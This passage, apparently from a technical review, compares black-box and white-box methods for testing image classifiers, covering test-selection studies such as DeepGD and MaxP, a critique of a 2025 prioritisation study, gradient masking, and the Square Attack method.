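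A direct comparison would have been fairly easy, because two of the researchers worked on both papers and both experiments used the same six network architectures and the same numbers of seeds and images per seed. The published counts are not a reliable substitute, because the tools had different limits on how they could change an image and because of the unexplained matches between LATTE's counts and ARGUS's results. LATTE has the higher count on VGG16 (5,513 against 4,752 for BayesWarp with SmoothGrad), and BayesWarp has the higher count on ResNet18 (5,265 against 4,802).

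BayesWarp found fewer failures without its saliency map. This comparison partly tests the effect of access within a single tool, but removing the map also let BayesWarp change the whole image. Restricting it to a random region of the same size as the one the map selected would show how much of the drop in failures came from the missing information.

### Ranking a fixed pool of images

Test selection avoids the problem of representation. The tester chooses a small number of images from an unlabelled pool for people to label. Every method ranks the same images, so only the ranking signal differs.

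Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, present a black-box selection tool that combines geometric diversity with uncertainty. It measures uncertainty with the Gini score:

Gini = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

Here *p*ᵢ is the score for class *i*. An image with scores of 0.98 and 0.02 has a Gini score of 0.04, while one with scores of 0.55, 0.43 and 0.02 has a Gini score of 0.51. DeepGD uses a genetic algorithm to find sets of images that are both uncertain and varied.

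Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DeepGD with white-box methods based on neuron coverage and surprise, and with simpler black-box methods such as MaxP, which ranks images by 1 minus the highest class score. The table shows each method's fault detection rate for sets of 100 images. This rate is the number of fault clusters the method finds, divided by the most it could find with that many images. For coverage and surprise, the table gives the best result from any version, which favours the white-box methods.

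| Classifier | Random | Best coverage | Best surprise | MaxP | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network (CIFAR-10) | 14% | 21% | 35% | 55% | 59% |
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | 11% | 17% | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | 12% | 25% | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 13% | 19% | 33% | 35% | 40% |
| LeNet-4 (Fashion MNIST) | 10% | 18% | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| LeNet-5 (SVHN) | 11% | 12% | 19% | 43% | 47% |

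MaxP beats the best white-box method in every row, by 2 to 24 percentage points, and also beats it with sets of 300 and 500 images. DeepGD's lead over MaxP is smaller and may be partly due to its diversity score, which uses the same VGG16 features as the fault clusters. MaxP does not use those features, so they cannot explain its lead over the white-box methods.

These results are good evidence that class scores are better than coverage or surprise for choosing which images to label. They do not show that internal information is useless, because an untested white-box signal might do better.

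Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, found a smaller difference. Their black-box measure divides a latent space into cells and counts how many a test set reaches. With two latent dimensions split into ten sections each, a test set that reaches 64 of the 100 cells has 64% coverage. Across nine networks, test sets built using this measure were more balanced than those built using white-box coverage, but found slightly fewer failures. The results depended heavily on the dataset, network and settings.

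### The 2025 study of learning-based prioritisation

Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, rank images using only the classifier's predicted labels. They train a small substitute network to copy those labels, then make many slightly damaged copies of the substitute. They prioritize images whose labels change in many of these copies.

Rahman and Eisty conclude that their method consistently beats the baselines. Their results table does not support this. The method has the highest fault detection rate in only 12 of the 24 experiments, and random selection beats it in eight. These are the averages of the 24 printed rates for seven of the ten methods:

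| Ranking signal | What it reads from the classifier | Average fault detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| MaxP | Class scores | 92.4% |
| DeepGini (Gini score) | Class scores | 91.2% |
| Learning-based method | Predicted labels | 91.1% |
| Random | Nothing | 89.0% |
| Neuron activation coverage | Activations | 88.3% |
| Distance-based surprise | Activations | 60.6% |
| Kernel density estimation | Activations | 22.4% |

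The order again favours class scores, but the study is weak evidence for this. Two of the printed rates exceed 100%, which the formula rules out. Random selection also does suspiciously well. If each misclassified image counts as a fault, a random set could find 89% of the faults only by including about 89% of the pool. Since 25% to 42% of the images in each pool were misclassified, even the worst possible ranking would find more than half of the faults with a set that large, yet kernel density estimation averages 22.4%.

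A separate measure shows how early each method places the misclassified images. A random order should score about 0.5, and the learning-based method scored between 0.494 and 0.505.

The two surprise-like methods did best at finding different pairs of true and predicted labels, so internal signals may help with variety. However, some of those results exceed their theoretical maximum.

Rahman and Eisty's ranking method is black-box, but they made the images in the pool with the fast gradient sign method and another gradient-based attack, so the whole procedure required white-box access.

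### Why selection results may not apply to generation

Ranking existing images requires one number for each image. Generating new images also requires a direction in which to change an image, which is the main thing a gradient provides. A signal can therefore be poor for ranking but useful for generation, or the reverse. The selection studies compare class scores with activations and do not test gradients as a guide for changing images.

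Among ordinary photographs, images with uncertain scores are often ones the classifier gets wrong, and each has a correct label to check against. A generator that maximises uncertainty can instead produce a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9, which has no clear label. It may also miss confident errors. If the classifier gives a clear 4 a score of 0.99 for "9", an uncertainty ranking such as MaxP places the image near the bottom, although the error is serious.

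### Gradient masking and Square Attack

Gradients can also be uninformative. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before processing it. A pixel value of 0.62 becomes 0.6, and a tiny change to it has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Raising the value to 0.67 rounds it to 0.7, which could change the label. When a classifier looks robust to a gradient search but is still easy to fool, the problem is called gradient masking.

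Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that masking has made many defences look stronger than they were. It can also defeat black-box attacks that estimate gradients from tiny changes to the input. In the rounding example, such an attack would submit pixel values of 0.62 and 0.621, get the same scores and estimate a slope of zero. Masking therefore affects methods that rely on local slopes, whether they are white-box or black-box.

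Their own method, Square Attack, makes larger changes and uses only class scores. It first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, each changing every colour channel by +ε or −ε. At each step, it picks a square at a random position, changes each colour channel across the square by either +ε or −ε, and keeps the result if the margin falls. The squares shrink as the search continues. Squares that start at 5% of the area of a 224-by-224 photograph are 50 pixels wide. With a budget of 10,000 steps, their area halves eight times, leaving them about three pixels wide.

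Square Attack's search is similar to BET's, but BET divides the image into fixed slices, while Square Attack can place its squares anywhere. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack of its kind. On some standard benchmarks, it also succeeded more often than gradient-based white-box attacks.

In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein included Square Attack in AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks for testing defences. The other three use gradients, so Square Attack serves as a check on them. If it fools a classifier that they could not, their gradients may have been misleading.

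Ordinary classifiers can have a milder form of the problem. The slope of a softmax score *p* with respect to the number that softmax converts into it is *p*(1 − *p*), so if a classifier gives a clear image of a 4 a score of 0.999999, the slope is only about 0.000001. Internal access helps here because a white-box tool can use the numbers before softmax instead. A black-box tool usually has no access to those numbers, and if the classifier reports rounded scores, the tool may not detect small improvements.

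A later assessment, *RobustBlack* (2024), lists avoiding gradient masking among Square Attack's strengths but notes that the attack's performance varies considerably between networks and datasets. Its random search may also be less efficient than gradients at producing a particular wrong label. This matters for testers who want many different wrong labels from each seed, because they have to run a separate search for each label.
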